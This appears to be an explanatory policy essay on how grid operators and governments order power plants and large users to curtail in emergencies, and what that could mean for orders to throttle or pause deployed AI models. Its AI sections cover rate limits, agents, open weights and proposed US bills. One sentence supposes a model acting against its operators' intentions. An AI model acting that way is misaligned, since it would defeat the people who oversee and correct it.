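# Emergency Curtailment Powers in Electricity Grids as a Model for Slowing or Pausing Deployed AI Systems

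## How a power grid is kept in balance and how an AI service is run

Emergency curtailment powers let electricity grid operators or a government order privately owned power plants and large electricity users to run, cut back or disconnect when the grid is in danger. Grid authorities across North America and Europe hold such powers under written rules, and they use the milder ones quite often. A company that connects a plant to the grid accepts that it will sometimes have to follow these orders.

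Deployed AI has no equivalent of the grid's emergency curtailment powers. A deployed AI system is a trained model that people or other software can call on, as opposed to one still in training or internal testing, and a handful of companies now run such models for hundreds of millions of users. Those companies can slow or switch off their own products at will, but governments have no settled procedure that specifies what finding triggers an order to do so and who bears the cost. The nearest precedent came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models for every customer to comply with an export-control directive, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts. A month later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, a bill that would create a standing power of this kind. How much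 of the grid's practice could carry over to AI depends first on how the two systems work.

### Supply, demand and frequency

Although batteries are spreading fast, storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so plants have to produce it at the moment somebody uses it. Operators also can't send it down a chosen wire. Current spreads along every available path, and when a line or a plant fails, the load on the others shifts at once. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US grid regulator, describes each connected network as essentially one large machine. North America has four of these networks, and the largest covers the eastern two-thirds of the United States and a good part of Canada. If a big generator in Kentucky fails, instruments from Miami to Toronto register the loss.

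They register a dip in frequency. Mains current alternates direction, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The big conventional generators on a network all spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency. When users draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the momentum of the generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the plants supply too much, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. An operator can therefore tell whether supply matches demand from a single frequency reading, which is much the same anywhere on the network.

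Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) must routinely keep the grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz, and in normal conditions it aims to stay within 0.2 (NESO, *What is frequency?*). Small deviations are harmless, but large ones can shake turbine blades enough to damage them, so generators carry relays that disconnect them from the grid when the frequency strays too far for too long. Disconnecting protects the generator but worsens the power shortage, which may cause more generators to disconnect. A failure at one plant can spread through a whole region this way.

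Most of the correcting happens before any person gets involved. The momentum of the turbines briefly delays the effects of an imbalance. Governors, which adjust the steam going into a turbine, react within a fraction of a second, and NESO's Dynamic Containment service responds within half a second. Over minutes and hours, operators send dispatch instructions telling power plants how much to produce, and they normally call on the cheapest plants first. They also keep an operating reserve of generating capacity they can add, or consumption they can cut, at short notice. Under a planning rule called N-1, the grid must always be able to lose its most important plant or line without the rest failing. After such a loss, FERC staff explain, operators have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within its normal limits.

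*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC and NERC (which writes North American reliability standards), describes how Texas ran out of spare generating capacity early on 15 February. Extreme cold had knocked out power plants and much of the gas supply that fed others, while demand for heating set a winter record of nearly 70,000 megawatts. Frequency began to fall shortly after midnight. At 1:20 a.m. the operators ordered the first load shedding, deliberately disconnecting users to save the rest of the grid, but plants kept failing. If frequency had stayed below a critical threshold for nine minutes, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the entire Texas network. It stayed there for more than four minutes before recovering. By that evening the operators had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand.

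The operators saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages. Storm damage to local lines accounts for part of this harm, but curtailment does harm of its own even when it works.

Grid operators have to control voltage as well as frequency. Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that pushes current along a line, and operators have to maintain it area by area because the means of supporting it work only over short distances. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire load in a cascade of about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Frequency fell to 48 hertz and automatic load shedding began, according to the timeline in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know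 about the blackout*, but the system still collapsed. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published an expert panel's finding that many faults had interacted, including gaps in voltage control. Falling frequency is the best-understood danger signal on a grid, but it can appear too late to be useful.

### The parties in an electricity system

Companies own most power plants, and cities or public agencies own some. Other companies own the network, which consists of the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances and the local wires that deliver it to users. Most users are small, but a smelter, a chemical works or a large data centre may draw as much power as a town, and some users of that size connect directly to the high-voltage network.

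A system operator keeps the grid in balance minute by minute and instructs the plants and users connected to it. In Britain, NESO does this for the whole country. In the United States, several kinds of body share the job. FERC staff count about 101 balancing authorities, which match generation to demand within their own areas, and about 174 transmission operators, which look after the lines. Above them are 16 reliability coordinators, which monitor wide areas and have the authority to step in when an emergency threatens. A system operator need not own any power stations, because its authority comes from rules and agreements that the owners accept as a condition of taking part.

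The regulator supervises those rules but does not operate the grid. NERC, an independent non-profit organisation, drafts the American reliability standards, and FERC approves them or directs changes. Once approved, the standards bind every registered user, owner and operator of the transmission system, with substantial fines for violations. The energy ministry, which in the US is the Department of Energy, has no part in daily balancing, but it can issue an emergency order in a crisis. Private owners must obey this order, which is separate from the operator's routine instructions, for the length of the emergency.

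### How an AI model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to input. To sell the model as a service, a company loads copies of the weights onto specialised chips in data centres. When a person types into an app, or a piece of software sends text through a programmatic interface (a channel that one program uses to call another), the chips run the model to produce an answer. This is called inference. Because the weights never leave the data centre, every request has to pass through machines controlled by the company or its partners, who can refuse any request.

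They do so all the time. *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for businesses and programmers who use its Claude models, shows how fine the control already is. Each customer organisation has a usage tier that depends on its history and standing. The tier sets, separately for most models, how many requests the organisation may send each minute and how many tokens, or fragments of words, it may send and receive. An organisation on the lowest of the three standard tiers can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and one on the highest can send 13,000 requests and 10 million input tokens. On the lowest tier, the Fable models, the strongest that Anthropic sells to the general public, have a quarter of Opus 5.5's input allowance. A program that exceeds its limit gets an error message, usually with a number of seconds to wait. Customers also have monthly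 spending caps, and a customer that reaches its cap loses access until the next month unless Anthropic agrees to raise it.

Anthropic set these limits to prevent abuse and manage capacity, not for use in a national emergency. But a company that can limit tokens per minute for each customer and each model can also lower those limits. It therefore has most of the technical means for throttling, which is reducing how much, how fast or for whom an AI system runs without stopping it altogether. The AI company fills the roles of both plant owner and grid operator, and no outside operator sends it instructions.

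Cloud companies are compute providers, which own or rent out the data centres on which AI models run, and several of them also resell the models. Anthropic (2026) trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and offers it on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. The company that sets the rate limits can differ from one product to the next. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic manages the limits directly and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, leaves them out of its own quota system. An order to slow a model everywhere would have to reach whoever sets the limits for each product. Changing how the model itself runs is harder, because the same model has to behave alike on several kinds of chip. When Anthropic traced weeks of degraded answers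 in 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, the programmer Willison (2025) remarked on how much complexity this mixture of platforms added.

An overloaded AI service also fails differently from an overloaded grid. It slows down, and excess requests wait or return an error. Anthropic acknowledged in its April announcement that rapid growth had hurt reliability at peak hours. This inconvenienced its customers but didn't affect other companies' AI, because AI services have no shared frequency that one company's excess demand could pull down. Grid operators curtail to protect the grid, whereas a government would curtail an AI model to prevent harm outside the service, whether from people misusing the model or from the model acting against its operators' intentions. The service itself might be working normally.

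Much of that concern is about agents. An agent is a model working in a loop. It takes a step, such as running a program or sending a message, examines the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Anthropic hosts agents for its customers under separate limits, which allow an organisation 300 requests a minute to create agents, working sessions and the like, and 1,200 a minute to look them up. Lowering such limits would slow the start of new agents but would not stop an agent already halfway through rewriting a company's files. Cutting that agent off might leave the files in a worse state than letting it finish.

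All of this assumes that the weights stay with the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware, so the developer has no list of its users and no way to switch off their copies. The bill before the US House of Representatives would apply to companies that offer a model through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That definition could cover a large firm that hosts an open-weight model for others, but not a company that runs a copy on its own machines for its own use. A grid counterpart is a private diesel generator with no grid connection, which no system operator can dispatch. The operator can ignore the generator because it cannot bring the grid down, whereas a downloaded model can do damage wherever it runs.

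### Limits on a running model and limits on training

Debates about "pausing AI" conflate several measures. A government could have a company throttle a model, so that everyone gets less of it or some users get none. It could also have the company restrict what the model does, for instance by disabling its ability to write attack code. Pausing stops inference for all users while the company keeps the weights ready to restore service. Withdrawal takes the model away from users with no planned return, though it may come back if the government reverses its decision. The House bill's graduated list separates throttling, disabling a capability, suspension and shutdown. It also includes moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. This is a fallback model, an older or weaker one that users can work with while the main one is restricted.

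None of these measures limits training. To do that, a government would bar or delay the making of new models, perhaps by capping the computing power a company may use to train one. Limiting training is roughly like refusing a permit for a new power station, while limiting a deployed system is like ordering a running station to cut its output. Officials can take months to decide on a permit, and nobody yet depends on the new station's electricity. An order to cut output may have to take effect within minutes, and it affects people who are using the power. Lieu's bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, but it would not restrict what a company trains. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, has a wider stated purpose, federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of the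 most advanced AI.

The two policies do overlap, because the same chips can be used for training and inference. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips both to train Claude and to serve it. Unless an emergency order prohibited it, a company that had to cut inference could use at least some of the idle chips for training. An order meant only to slow a deployed model might then speed up the development of its successor.

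## Who may give orders to private power plants and large users

A plant owner's duty to follow orders comes first from the connection agreement, a contract with the network company that sets the conditions for staying connected. FERC's standard agreement for large American generators, for example, lets the network company require a plant to reduce or interrupt deliveries that could harm the network. In Great Britain, large generators also need a licence that requires them to follow the Grid Code, the technical rules for the high-voltage network. Large users take on similar duties through tariffs, the published terms on which a utility supplies them. A factory can choose a tariff that lets the utility cut its supply at short notice, usually in return for a lower price.

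Operators rely on these agreements every day without declaring an emergency. Governments reserve emergency orders for situations the agreements can't handle. In the United States, the Department of Energy has mostly used such orders to keep plants running rather than to reduce their output.

### Instructions from the control room

Two North American reliability standards give the everyday duty legal force. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to keep their areas reliable by acting themselves or by issuing Operating Instructions, which are commands to change or hold the state of part of the grid, such as a generator's output or a switch's position. Companies that operate generators must comply, and so must distribution providers, which run the local wires. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4, 2017) extends this duty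 to instructions from reliability coordinators, which transmission operators and balancing authorities must also follow.

Canadian provinces use the same texts, and their lists show that both versions are current. Ontario has enforced TOP-001-6 since April 2024, and its system operator, IESO, lists no replacement in *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026). New Brunswick's energy regulator, NBEUB, still includes IRO-001-4 in its *Reliability Standards* list.

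A company may refuse an instruction only if it can't physically carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A coal unit that takes hours to heat up can't start in ten minutes, and an owner need not run a turbine beyond its rated limits. A company may not refuse because it would lose money. It has to tell the operator that it can't comply, and it must be able to show an auditor the rule it relied on. Under IRO-001-4, both sides keep voice recordings for 90 days and other records for 12 months. An AI company ordered to stop its agents at once might also object on safety grounds if the agents were halfway through a task.

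The duty to obey doesn't depend on an emergency. NERC replaced the term "Reliability Directive" in an earlier version of the coordination standard with "Operating Instruction" after FERC wrote that directives should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies". Plant staff don't have to judge how serious the situation is before they comply. They also follow routine instructions so often that an urgent one needs no new procedure, whereas AI companies have had no such practice with outside instructions.

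The coordination standard classes every failure to comply as a severe violation. The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. But a fine comes too late to help during the emergency. NERC must first give notice and offer a hearing, and its penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after it files the case with FERC, which may change or cancel the penalty. If a plant won't reduce its output, grid operators can usually open a switch and disconnect it, but they have no comparable way to make an unwilling plant start up. Outside authorities can't disconnect an AI service in this way unless a compute provider is willing, or legally bound, to cut it off.

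Neither standard directly requires large users to obey an operator's orders. When an operator has to cut consumption, it usually instructs the distribution provider, which disconnects users or reduces their supply. A smelter on the high-voltage network may instead have to respond under its connection agreement or tariff. Reliability standards can bind users too, so NERC could write one that addresses them. For now, most users affected by an operator's order lose service without receiving an instruction themselves. Customers of a throttled AI model would be in much the same position.

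### The legal status of NERC

NERC doesn't give plants hour-to-hour orders, and under a note to its governing statute in the U.S. Code, it is not a department, agency or instrumentality of the United States. Congress provided for such a body in 2005, in section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and FERC certified NERC for the role on 20 July 2006 (NERC, 2017).

To win certification, NERC needed rules that kept it independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors. It also had to allow public comment on draft standards and spread its costs fairly among electricity users. FERC approves a standard only if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. FERC sends rejected standards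 back to NERC and can order NERC to draft a standard on a particular problem. NERC cannot order anyone to build a power plant or transmission line.

Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2025), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, call NERC a self-regulatory organisation and argue that it has been too slow to adopt the methods needed for a grid with much more wind and solar power. Their criticism matters for any plan to let the AI industry write its own rules, because AI has changed much faster than the grid.

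### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

A grid operator can't always get what it needs by issuing instructions. A plant may be unable to run without exceeding its legal pollution limits, or two companies may refuse to connect their networks. In the United States, the Secretary of Energy can intervene in such cases under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act.

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935, with the First World War in mind. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how factories making war supplies exhausted the power available around Niagara Falls, Buffalo and Pittsburgh. Capacity elsewhere stood idle because few lines connected local systems. Colonel Charles Keller, who investigated the shortages for the Secretary of War, recommended connecting the systems. A Senate committee later described the section as "a temporary power designed to avoid a repetition"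 of wartime conditions, and noted that droughts could cause similar crises.

The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, used the section 22 times during the Second World War. In June 1941 it found an emergency in the south-eastern states, where defence production had pushed up demand, and issued ten orders in one day. One of them required a new 100,000-volt circuit between substations belonging to Duke Power and the Carolina Aluminum Company. The first orders mostly dealt with private companies that had kept their systems separate. Klass and Owen note that some had done so to avoid federal regulation.

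The section's main paragraph has hardly changed since. As it stands in the U.S. Code, the power applies during any war in which the United States is engaged. At other times there must be a finding that an emergency exists because of one of the following:

- a sudden increase in demand for electricity;
- a shortage of electricity;
- a shortage of facilities to generate or transmit it;
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants;
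- "other causes".

The text still gives the power to "the Commission", but Congress moved it to the new Secretary of Energy in 1977, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) explains. The Secretary can act with or without a complaint, prior notice or a hearing. An order may require temporary connections between facilities and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity the Secretary judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

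An official finding triggers an order, with no required frequency reading or reserve level. In August 2025 the Secretary ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay available. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes the finding, which cited a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes", nearly the statute's own wording. Such broad wording lets a minister respond to unforeseen emergencies, but it makes it hard for an owner to tell when an order would be unlawful. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant, the first such ruling on the recent orders.

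Section 202(c) first leaves the terms of payment to the companies. If they can't agree, the government may hold a hearing and then set just and reasonable terms, including compensation. The hearing can take place after the order takes effect, so a plant may have to start running before it knows what it will earn.

In 2015 Congress added rules for orders that may conflict with environmental law. Such an order must limit a plant's required operation to the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and it must limit environmental harm as far as practicable. It expires after at most 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must first consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake. The renewed order must include the conditions that agency considers necessary, unless the Secretary explains publicly why a condition would defeat the order's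 purpose.

In return, nothing the owner has to do to comply with the order counts as a violation of environmental law, and nobody can prosecute or sue the owner under that law for doing it. This protection holds even if a court later cancels the order, so the owner can obey without first working out whether the order will survive. It doesn't extend to claims outside environmental law, such as a customer's claim for breach of contract. The 90-day limit also applies only to orders that conflict with environmental law. For other orders, the section sets no maximum length, although the connections they require must be "temporary".

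The shield also removes one of a plant's grounds for refusing an operator's instruction. Without an emergency order, a plant can decline to run if running would breach its pollution permit. *The New Reliability Override* (Rolsma 2025) describes how operators facing blackouts began to use section 202(c) for this purpose under the first Trump administration and continued under Biden. During a heat wave in September 2023, the Department of Energy let one coal unit and 16 gas units in Texas exceed their pollution limits if the grid needed them, for four hours on each of two days. The department removed the legal obstacle but left the operator to decide whether it needed the plants.

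This division of labour has weakened since 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led to emergency orders from 2000 to 1 October 2026, 23 of them in 2025 or 2026. Many of the recent orders, like earlier ones, answered grid operators' requests during heat waves and storms. Others delayed the closure of old power plants, apparently without a request from the operators. Even these orders go through grid operators. *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), a note from the law firm Jones Day, reports that they direct balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to "take all measures necessary" to keep the plants available.

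The government has begun to apply this power to large users too. Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would issue orders to bring backup generators into use, but only at non-critical sites and only when the grid's own plants fell short. These generators typically belong to electricity customers, who keep them for blackouts. Seven operators obtained such orders around Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, and seven more orders followed in the summer. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much the generators ran.

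None of the orders on the department's website has tested whether section 202(c) can make a generator cut its output. The Congressional Research Service reads the section as covering almost any temporary change to how the system operates, so such an order might well be lawful. But the section's wording is about requiring generation and delivery, and every order from 2000 to 2024 either directed certain generators to run as needed or temporarily connected the Texas grid to its neighbours. Section 202(c) is therefore a weak precedent for an order to pause an AI model. The operator's routine power to turn plants down, which rests on standing rules and doesn't require a minister's order, is a closer precedent.

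### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Also in 2015, Congress created a second emergency power, for attacks and solar storms. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act defines a "grid security emergency" much more narrowly than section 202(c) defines an emergency. The cause must be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the sun) or a direct physical attack. The event must also significantly harm the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or of equipment that supplies important defence sites. Imminent danger of such an event also qualifies.

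Before the Secretary of Energy can act, the President must identify the emergency in a written directive or determination. Under the department's procedures in the eCFR, the emergency counts as declared once the Secretary has received that document. The President must also promptly send its contents and the justification to the relevant committees of Congress. The Secretary may order whatever emergency measures seem necessary to protect or restore reliability, again without notice or a hearing. The orders can bind NERC, the regional bodies that enforce its standards, and any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, so they can apply directly to a large user.

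An order lasts no more than 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the President makes a new written finding each time. A company that complies gets the same protection from environmental law as under section 202(c), and doesn't violate reliability standards by doing what the order requires. But the section doesn't protect it from lawsuits if it is grossly negligent in carrying out the order.

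Section 215A also requires the government, as far as practicable, to give key staff at the affected companies temporary access to classified information about the emergency. Where time allows, the Secretary must consult those companies before issuing the order. An AI company might be ordered to restrict a model because of an intelligence report that its engineers have never seen. The engineers would need some of that information to choose a measure that worked. Section 215A offers tested wording for a rule that would give them access, although the practice has not been tested.

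### Germany, Great Britain and Australia

Germany's Energy Industry Act sets the order in which transmission operators take measures to protect the grid. Section 12 requires them to control the flow of electricity and help keep the system secure (gesetze.legal, *§ 12 EnWG*, in German). Section 13 applies when security or reliability is in danger. Operators start with network measures, such as switching lines, and market measures, such as calling on reserves or on users who have agreed by contract to reduce their consumption. Stiftung Umweltenergierecht (2018), a research foundation, describes these two kinds of measures as the short-term tools for managing congestion. If these measures can't remove the danger in time, the operators have both the power and the duty to adjust all generation, transit and consumption in their areas, or to require others to do so. While these compulsory measures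 last, the law suspends the contractual obligations they affect and excludes liability for financial loss.

Section 13a obliges plants of 100 kilowatts or more to change their output when a transmission operator tells them to. The Act classes this as a market measure because the owner is compensated, even though the owner has no choice. Section 13b, in the text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, covers plants that owners want to close. A transmission operator can keep a large plant open if the grid needs it and the regulator approves, usually for no more than two years. The recent American orders were also meant to keep plants from closing, but they used a power designed for sudden emergencies.

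Great Britain separates the operator's power from the minister's, as the United States does. Under the Grid Code, NESO can issue an emergency instruction when, in its reasonable opinion, the integrity of the transmission system requires it. For example, NESO may order a generator to disconnect or a local network company to cut demand. The recipient must respond without delay. It may refuse only on grounds of safety to people or plant, and must report those grounds immediately by telephone. The North American rules also allow refusal when an instruction conflicts with other laws.

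In a prolonged shortage, ministers can use the Energy Act 1976. They first need an Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch approves on ministers' advice. One ground for the order is an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies that makes exceptional temporary powers necessary. While the order is in force, the Secretary of State can direct how businesses produce, supply and use energy. Such directions suit rationing electricity over days or weeks but would be far too slow to respond to a fall in frequency.

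Australia gives its market operator, AEMO, an unusually broad power over the grid in the eastern and southern states. Under clause 4.8.9 of the National Electricity Rules, AEMO can require a registered participant, such as a generator or network company, to do anything AEMO is satisfied is necessary to keep the power system secure and reliable or to restore it. When AEMO expects a shortfall, it normally tells the market first and estimates the latest time at which it would have to intervene, so that companies can offer more supply on their own. A participant must use reasonable endeavours to comply with a direction. It may decline if it reasonably believes that complying would endanger the public, risk serious damage to equipment or break another law, but it must tell AEMO at once. AEMO must revoke a direction as soon as it is no longer needed.

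A law on pausing AI models could include both an end date and a duty to revoke, because they guard against different mistakes. With a fixed limit like the 15 days in section 215A, officials have to justify an order again to keep it in force, even if everyone has stopped paying attention to it. A duty to revoke requires them to end the order early if the danger ends before the term does.

| Power | Who orders | Whom | On what finding | For how long | Right to refuse |
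|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American standards TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4 | Transmission operator, balancing authority or reliability coordinator | Generator operators, distribution providers and other grid operators | The operator's judgement that reliability requires it | No fixed limit | Physical impossibility, or conflict with safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements |
| US Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Secretary of Energy | Electricity companies, often through grid operators | War, or the Secretary's finding of an emergency | Temporary; 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law | None listed, but courts can review the order |
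| US Federal Power Act, section 215A | Secretary of Energy | NERC, regional bodies, and owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | The President's written finding of a grid security emergency | 15 days, renewable with a new presidential finding | None listed |
| German Energy Industry Act, section 13, compulsory stage | Transmission operator | Generators and users in its area | A danger that network and market measures can't remove in time | Until the danger has passed | None listed |
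| British Grid Code, emergency instructions | NESO | Companies connected to the system | NESO's reasonable opinion that the system's integrity requires it | No fixed limit | Safety of people or plant |
| British Energy Act 1976 | Secretary of State | Businesses that produce, supply or use energy | An Order in Council, for instance on an actual or threatened supply emergency | While the Order in Council is in force | None listed |
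| Australian National Electricity Rules, clause 4.8.9 | AEMO | Registered participants | AEMO is satisfied that the step is necessary for a secure and reliable system | Until AEMO revokes it, as soon as the need has passed | Danger to the public, serious risk to equipment, or breach of another law |

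## The steps from first warning to forced disconnection

Grid operators normally disconnect users against their will only after milder measures, taken in an order set in advance, have failed. North American operators share a scale of three Energy Emergency Alert levels to show how serious a shortage is. At level 1, an operator has committed all its available plants and may not be able to keep its required reserves. At level 2, it calls on users who have agreed to cut back, and it appeals to the public to save power. At level 3, it disconnects firm load, which is the consumption of users who have made no such agreement, or expects to do so very soon. Under MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022), which cover much of the central United States, preparations to disconnect firm load begin at level 2.

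ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, publishes its thresholds in detail, and in February 2021 it went through all three levels in about an hour. It has to handle most shortages alone because its links to neighbouring networks can bring in at most 1,220 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of that month's peak demand.

### Warnings and early measures

The earliest warnings come from weather forecasts. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT's meteorologist began alerting colleagues to the 2021 cold on 28 January, 18 days before the grid ran short. On 8 February ERCOT issued an Operating Condition Notice, its lowest grade of warning, telling power companies to review their fuel supplies, consider delaying maintenance and protect their equipment against the cold. An Advisory, a Watch and an Emergency Notice followed over the next five days, all before any Energy Emergency Alert. ERCOT also sends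 early notices to the public, which, according to its *Grid Conditions Notifications* (2025), don't mean it expects an emergency.

When a shortage is close, ERCOT's operators rely mainly on a measure called Physical Responsive Capability, the capacity that can respond immediately to a drop in frequency. It includes generators with spare output and users who can switch off. If it falls below 3,000 megawatts, ERCOT can declare a Watch and call on its Emergency Response Service, according to ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026). Businesses in this service have contracts to cut their consumption or start their own generators within either 10 or 30 minutes.

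The operators have several other options before they declare an alert. Under the procedure that ERCOT (2026) brought into force on 1 September, they can start idle reserve plants and ask neighbouring operators to release plants that can connect to either grid. They can agree with a network company to load a line up to a limit it can withstand for only 15 minutes. The state's environmental regulator may also choose not to penalise plants that exceed their pollution limits. Most users would notice only an appeal in the media to save electricity.

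### The thresholds in Texas

ERCOT declares an alert when its reserves fall below a set number of megawatts and it doesn't expect them to recover within 30 minutes. Frequency can also trigger levels 2 and 3. The table combines the triggers in the September procedure with the planning estimates in ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026).

| Level | Reserves below | Frequency trigger | Main measures |
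|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 MW | None | Start any remaining plants; import up to 1,220 MW; bring in up to 2,184 MW from plants that can switch between grids |
| 2 | 2,000 MW | Below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Appeal to the public; cut up to 1,000 MW at industrial sites paid to be available, and 70–300 MW through utilities' own programmes; lower the voltage to save 1,200–1,300 MW |
| 3 | 1,500 MW | Below 59.91 Hz for 20 minutes, or below 59.8 Hz for any time | Order utilities to disconnect firm load |

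Utilities slightly reduce the voltage on their local wires, so that many heaters, lamps and motors draw less power but keep working. ERCOT can expect to save more power this way than through all the industrial users it pays to be available at level 2. It can also use voltage reduction before an alert if it doesn't expect to need it later.

Some industrial users have relays that disconnect them automatically when frequency falls to 59.7 hertz, and operators can also instruct them to switch off earlier. Switching them off early relieves the shortage but leaves the grid with less protection against another power plant failure, because a factory that is already off can't respond to the next sudden drop in frequency.

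Before ordering forced outages, operators must check that all contracted users have been called on. They also order grid batteries to stop charging, with a few exceptions. They then order outages in blocks of 100 megawatts, each enough to supply about 25,000 homes at peak hours. Under ERCOT's procedures (ERCOT, 2025), the operator on duty can order the outages without approval from anyone more senior.

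### Why the last step is automatic

Operators can manage a slow decline in frequency by telephone. After the sudden loss of several large plants, they may have only a second or two. The initial rate of fall is:

df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

- df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second.
- f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America.
- ΔP is the generation lost, in megawatts.
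- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the time for which the spinning machines on the grid could supply their full rated output from their energy of motion alone.
- S is the combined rating of those machines in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of generator size roughly comparable to megawatts.

H multiplied by S is the energy stored in the machines' motion. The formula includes a 2 because this energy rises with the square of their speed, so slowing them by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of it.

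Suppose a grid with 60,000 MVA of spinning machines and an H of 4 seconds loses 3,000 megawatts. Its frequency starts to fall at 60 × 3,000 / (2 × 4 × 60,000), or 0.375 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop from 60 to 59.3 hertz in about 1.9 seconds. In practice, governors, batteries and industrial users' relays would slow the fall, and engineers plan reserves to stop it in time.

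The grid in this example stores 240,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a little less than ERCOT's grid during the 2021 emergency, which stored between 254,000 and 349,000. ERCOT treats 94,000 as the critical minimum. At that level, the same loss would lower frequency to 59.3 hertz in about three-quarters of a second. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and don't normally add this kind of inertia, so a grid that depends on them needs other sources of very fast response.

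No control room could act that quickly. An ERCOT operator has to give the instruction, hear the utility repeat it correctly and confirm it, and then the utility has to open its switches. Utilities therefore install relays that measure frequency locally and disconnect circuits without waiting for an order, which is called underfrequency load shedding. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* lists "last resort system preservation measures" among its purposes.

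In 2021 the Texas relays were set to disconnect demand in three stages: 5 per cent at 59.3 hertz, a total of 15 per cent by 58.9 and 25 per cent by 58.5. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) replaced these with five stages of 5 per cent each and set a minimum delay of a tenth of a second. Smaller stages make it less likely that the relays will cut too much demand at once, which would push frequency above normal and could cause more plants to disconnect. FERC and NERC raised this danger after the 2021 storm.

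The relays can't handle every kind of decline. Under the Texas rules at the time of the storm, power plants could disconnect themselves if frequency stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for more than nine minutes, but the first load-shedding relays didn't act until it fell to 59.3. If frequency settled between those two figures, plants could disconnect before the relays had disconnected any users. Only the operators could prevent a collapse in that case. Operators may also have to order more outages after the relays have acted if frequency doesn't recover, as ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) specifies.

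### Deciding in advance who loses power

ERCOT decides how many megawatts to cut. Each utility has to shed a share based on its past peak demand, and it chooses which circuits to disconnect. ERCOT doesn't oversee these local plans. This arrangement relies on the utilities' knowledge of their own networks and spares ERCOT from weighing one neighbourhood against another during an emergency, but it also means that ERCOT may not know what its order will disconnect.

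Utilities leave circuits that serve critical users out of the forced disconnections. In Texas these users include hospitals, police and fire stations, water works, military sites, communications facilities and facilities needed to restore the grid, such as control centres. People who depend on medical equipment at home can register too, although ERCOT advises them to have a backup plan. Because a utility usually switches a whole circuit at a time, a hospital's neighbours often keep their power.

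Another set of circuits has automatic relays, and together these circuits must cover at least 25 per cent of demand. Utilities have to spread them across the region so that no single area takes the whole cut. They also try not to use these circuits for outages ordered by the control room, because that would leave the relays less demand to disconnect when frequency plunges.

The utility then uses rotating outages, disconnecting one group of the remaining circuits for a while, then restoring it and disconnecting another, so that each household loses power only briefly. This depends on having enough circuits to swap. The more power an operator has to cut, and the more users a utility protects, the longer everyone else goes without power.

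### Texas, 15 February 2021

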